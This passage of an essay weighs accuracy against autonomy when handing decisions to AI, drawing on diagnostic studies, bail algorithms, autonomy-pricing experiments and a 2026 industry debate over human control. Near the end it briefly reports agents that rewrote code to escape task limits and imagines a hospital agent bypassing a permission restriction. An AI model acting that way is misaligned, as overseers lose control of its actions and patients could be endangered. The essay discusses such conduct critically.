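| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who were better than the AI at recognising birds could also tell when to ignore it, but people who were poor at spotting fake reviews overruled good advice. In a similar medical study, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access. Where the machine is better, giving a person the final say can reduce accuracy, and a right to a human decision has to justify that loss. Some of the loss comes from badly designed cooperation, so it may shrink as people learn when to trust a program.

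### Microsoft's simulated patients

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that suggests a much larger loss of accuracy when doctors decide alone. Its system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, against 36% for doctors who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% against 47%. If these gaps held in practice, doctors working alone would misdiagnose 47 more of every 100 very hard cases than the system would, and 33 more of every 100 typical emergency cases.

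*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. It used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system saw only a few sentences about each patient, and a second program held the rest of the file and revealed findings only on request. For tests that the real patient never had, the program made up a plausible result. MAI-DxO is a language model that plays five doctors in turn. For example, one lists the likely diagnoses and another argues against the leading one.

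In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. A language model working without the panel treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis after $3,431 of tests. With the panel, the early questions included one about hand sanitiser, and the system reached the right diagnosis for $795. Working through cases this way tests diagnosis better than a multiple-choice exam does, because much of a doctor's work is choosing what to ask. The system did about as well on the 56 newest cases, which the researchers held back until they had finished designing it, so it probably wasn't just repeating published answers.

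The doctors worked under harder conditions than they would in a hospital. In the 2025 version they could not look anything up, and they averaged 20%. In the published comparison, which allowed reference materials, the average was 36%, so the rules of the test probably explain part of the original gap. All 21 doctors in the 2025 version were generalists, who would normally send such patients to a specialist. Each of these cases has a known answer because the patient's real doctors eventually found it. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether the fair comparison is with one doctor or with a whole hospital team.

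The 304 journal cases also include no healthy patients, so they can't show how often the system would find a disease that isn't there. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about headaches and 10 have a dangerous illness. A program that finds 9 of the 10 but wrongly flags 5% of the others would send about 50 healthy people for scans and perhaps biopsies. A doctor who finds 8 but wrongly flags 1% would alarm about 10 healthy people. Someone has to judge whether one more correct diagnosis is worth 40 more false alarms, but a test that uses only sick patients would rank the program higher without counting them.

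The emergency cases in the published study partly address the complaint that its other cases are too unusual. But EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study.

Evidence from real patients' records is mixed. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) reports that another study in *Science* found that OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on several kinds of diagnostic problem, including real emergency department cases. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports that an AI system diagnosed skin cancer better than less experienced clinicians but did not match expert dermatologists. The best systems probably now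 diagnose difficult cases better than most generalists working alone, but whether they do better than the right specialist seems to vary with the disease.

### What accuracy leaves open

A defender of human judgment can accept all these results and still resist the conclusion. One reply is that a machine can only be accurate about an aim that people have already agreed on. The bail program's predictions, for example, can be used to get either fewer missed court dates or fewer people in jail, depending on the cut-off. Cut-offs in between give many compromises, and data cannot determine how many missed court dates justify jailing one more person.

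This reply limits what the program should decide, but it doesn't show that the judges decided better. Kleinberg and colleagues considered whether judges had ignored the risk of missed court dates because they cared about something else, such as violent crime. They found that the program could improve on the judges by those standards too. A city could therefore debate the cut-off in public and then let the program apply it. If each judge used a private cut-off, the value judgment would be less open, and similar defendants might get different treatment.

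In medicine, people often agree about the diagnosis and still have to choose a treatment. Hamdy and colleagues (2023) followed 1,643 British men with early prostate cancer for about 15 years after randomly assigning them to surgery, radiotherapy or regular monitoring. About 3% died of the cancer, with little difference between the groups. The cancer spread in 9.4% of the monitored men and 4.7% of those assigned to surgery, but years later roughly twice as many men in the surgery group needed pads for leaking urine. Men with the same diagnosis may disagree about whether a lower chance of the cancer spreading is worth a higher risk of incontinence.

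A program could ask each man what he cares about and work out which treatment fits his answers. That might well help him, and would probably be more thorough than a hurried consultation. But the recommendation depends on his answers, and he may not know how much he minds either outcome until he has talked to someone who has lived with it. He can also change his mind as he learns more.

Some choices matter partly because a person makes them herself. Imagine a program that predicts a woman's vote with perfect accuracy and offers to cast it for her. If she accepted, the election result would be the same, but most people would think she had lost something. The same is true of proposing marriage or choosing a religion, but few people feel that way about ordering detergent.

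When someone can't choose, predicting what she would choose may be the best way to respect her wishes. Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies in which relatives and other representatives guessed what treatment a patient would want, and found that they were right 68% of the time. If a program could manage 80%, concern for an unconscious patient's autonomy would favour using the program over asking her husband. The reply that people should decide for themselves also gives doctors no reason to decide for them, so it protects the people a decision is about much better than it protects the professionals who make it.

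### Mistakes that everyone shares

One accurate program can do more harm than many less accurate people if it repeats the same mistakes wherever it is used. Suppose a doctor misses a certain disease in 20% of patients who have it, and a program misses it in 10%. A patient who feels worse can ask a second doctor, and if the two doctors' mistakes are independent, both will miss the disease only 4% of the time. But if she visits two hospitals that use the same program, the second will probably give her the same wrong answer as the first, so her risk stays near 10%.

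Assuming that the doctors err independently is optimistic, since they may have read the same textbooks and found the same symptoms misleading. If their mistakes were independent, a doctor and the program working separately would both miss the disease only 2% of the time, and two different programs only 1%. The example therefore supports using a variety of methods rather than favouring doctors over machines. It also explains why a doctor should form her own opinion before she sees the program's answer, because an opinion that copies the program adds nothing.

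When many decision-makers share a mistake, it can close off all of a person's options at once. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30% of good applicants, independently of each other. The chance that all ten reject a particular good applicant is about 6 in a million. If they all buy one program that wrongly rejects only 20%, each employer wrongly rejects fewer good applicants than before, but one good applicant in five is now rejected by all ten. In Raz's terms, these people no longer have an adequate range of options.

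Errors can also build up when programs pass work to each other. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) discusses networks of AI agents in which one agent might read a scan and another might plan the treatment. If five agents each do their part correctly 95% of the time, and a mistake at any step spoils the result, the network gets only about 77% of cases right. Checks between the steps would raise this figure, but a hospital still couldn't work out the network's accuracy from that of its best agent.

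### Diagnosis, treatment and career

Raz's test for following someone else's directive helps separate these cases. To pass the test, following the directive must help a person act better on her own reasons, and getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it herself.

A woman with chest pain wants to know whether she is having a heart attack. If a program has a better record with patients like her than anyone else she can reach, she should accept its answer, because people want a correct diagnosis more than they want to work it out themselves. Her doctor should usually accept it too. A generalist who treats the answer as one more opinion to weigh may lose the benefit of the program's accuracy, just as the parties to Raz's arbitration would lose the benefit of the arbitrator's judgment if they treated the ruling that way. The doctor should still depart from the answer if she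 finds a broken leg, meaning a decisive fact the program did not take into account, such as a laboratory mix-up of two blood samples. A specialist who is more accurate than the program has no reason to defer to it.

Choosing a treatment involves two questions. The first, which drug lowers blood pressure most, is like the diagnosis. The second, whether a man should put up with dizziness to lower his risk of a stroke, depends on what he wants from his life, and there the program may fail both parts of the test. It may not have enough information about his reasons, and it is usually more important that he decides for himself. A frightened patient may still have good reason to let his doctor or a program choose, but the decision is his to delegate, and the program's accuracy doesn't give anyone else the right to delegate it for him.

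A program with records of millions of working lives might predict quite well which career would satisfy a school-leaver. It could then pass the first part of the test, but it would normally fail the second, like the skier's matchmaker, because the choice is hers to make. Her choice also changes her reasons. Once she has decided to become a nurse and trained for two years, she has a new reason to put up with night shifts. No program could have found that reason in her earlier preferences.

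The second part of Raz's test compares the importance of deciding correctly with that of deciding for oneself, so the answer can change with the stakes. If the program found that a lung condition made mining very likely to kill her, getting the decision right would matter much more than it does when she is choosing between nursing and teaching. Even then, she could accept the finding as a diagnosis and choose among the remaining careers herself. The duty to defer is therefore strongest for questions of fact in decisions about other people, and weakest for questions of value in decisions about oneself.

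### What people pay to keep a decision

Economists have tried to measure how much people value making a decision themselves, apart from its results. In an experiment by Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), one participant could run a small project herself or leave it to a second participant. Effort cost money but raised the chance of success. The first participant stated the minimum effort the second would have to make before she would hand over the project, which showed the point at which she valued the two options equally.

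The researchers later turned each of those two options into a lottery with the same chances and payments but no decision to make. If she had cared only about money, the two lotteries should also have been worth the same to her. On average, participants valued the lottery that matched handing over control at 16.7% more than the one that matched keeping it. They had evidently given up about that much to keep control of the project.

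The project also affected the second participant's earnings, so some people may have been paying for power over someone else. Neri and Rommeswinkel tried to separate these motives in a later experiment, *Decision Rights: Freedom, Power, and Interference*. They found that participants mainly wanted to stop others from interfering with their results, and found no evidence that participants valued power or freedom of choice for its own sake. If so, people might pay less to keep a decision from a machine, because it has no wishes to impose, unless they suspect that its maker is imposing wishes through it.

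In a simpler design, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. To maximize their earnings, given their own estimates of who would do better, participants should have bet on themselves 56% of the time, but they did so 65% of the time. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to stay in control.

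People may be more willing to use an algorithm if they have a little control over its forecasts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to forecast students' test scores and let them choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. About a third chose the algorithm when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each one by up to a few points. Adjustments that small could not do much harm. A hospital or bank might preserve most of a program's accuracy by letting people make only small corrections, though that would not satisfy someone who objects to the whole decision.

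These prices are averages from laboratory experiments with small sums. Someone who weighs autonomy against efficiency can use them as a rough guide, but a Kantian will say that willingness to pay can't measure something that has no price. The participants also mostly paid with their own money. A doctor who would give up 15% of her earnings to make her own decisions has shown how much she values her discretion, but not that her patients should accept 15% more mistakes.

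Surveys of users suggest that most people do not look first for autonomy in an AI product. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI systems that differed in how far they followed 11 ethical principles. Overall, people gave most weight to privacy, fairness and transparency, and relatively little to sustainability and solidarity. Freedom and autonomy, which the researchers counted as one principle, ranked below the top three. The largest group, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility.

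The result depends partly on the categories. A person may want to see how a program reached its decision so that she can challenge it, but her answer counts towards transparency. Participants were also choosing a product for themselves, and someone who can pick another product already has some control. A defendant or benefit claimant might rank the principles differently. Carroll and colleagues found that preferences varied by country and by whether the system gave medical, financial or educational help, so a single ranking would fit few people well.

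### Governing society and completing a task

In November 2026, AI companies quarrelled publicly over the duty to defer. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that many people at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity should hand some decisions to AI systems far more intelligent than people. The reasoning she describes is the argument from accuracy on a much larger scale. It holds that if AI comes to cure diseases and avert disasters more reliably than people do, people who insist on staying in charge are being unreasonable and perhaps immoral. Its supporters draw a comparison with self-driving cars, and think people should let the cars drive once statistics show they are safer.

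Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Mills relied partly on unnamed sources for what Anthropic's employees believe. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Castro (2026) reports in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei accused Axios of blurring the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task. Axios stood by its report. Amodei wrote that people should never give up legitimate government or self-determination for the sake of "efficiency or security". But he thought giving AI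 more independence in tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug was clearly desirable in many cases and would save many lives, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026).

Amodei thus gives self-determination absolute priority in government and weighs benefits against drawbacks elsewhere. He compares rule by AI to autocracy, which would be wrong even if an autocrat made decisions more efficiently. This is a good answer to the argument from accuracy because, as Darwall said of the pension expert, knowing better does not give anyone the right to command.

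The distinction is clear for designing a drug or writing a constitution, but many public decisions fall between the two. Setting bail is a task that a program can complete in a second, but it also exercises the state's power to lock someone up. Amodei's demand that AI remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" suggests a way to handle such cases. A city that debates the cut-off for bail, publishes it and can change it next year still governs itself, even if a program applies the rule. It would govern itself much less if the program also chose the cut-off, or if officials no longer knew how to run the courts without the program.

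Amodei's earlier remarks mostly fit his distinction. In February he said that people would really want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and he has said that people will want to stay in charge of many decisions even if they decide worse. The economy he described in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* fits less easily, because AI systems would distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, and deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. However, he presented this as only one possibility and said the systems' standards could derive from human values.

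The effects of handing tasks to machines can also add up. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance or politics. Citizens could then keep all their votes but be unable to judge what they were voting on. Amodei sees a similar danger in letting AI systems build their successors without enough supervision, because their abilities might grow faster than people can control or adapt to them. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases such as "human control" for commercial and political advantage without changing what they build. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him.

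Microsoft had already put a form of this priority in writing in September 2026, when it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The draft ranks human control above a model's capability, its independence and finishing a task. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

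Such a rule will sometimes harm a patient. Suppose a hospital's AI agent concludes that a woman needs a scan, but it lacks permission to order one and the doctor on duty doesn't answer. Under the code, the agent may keep trying to reach someone but may not bypass the restriction, even if the scan would have found a blood clot. The argument for the rule is that an agent that breaks restrictions whenever it is confident will also break them when it is confident but wrong. Ranisch and Salloch mention agents that rewrote code to escape the limits on a task, and warn that such shortcuts could seriously endanger patients.

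The code would allow a program to make thousands of diagnoses without a doctor, as long as people can stop it. In a hospital, those people would usually be the staff. A patient who wants a doctor's opinion instead would still need the hospital to give her that choice.
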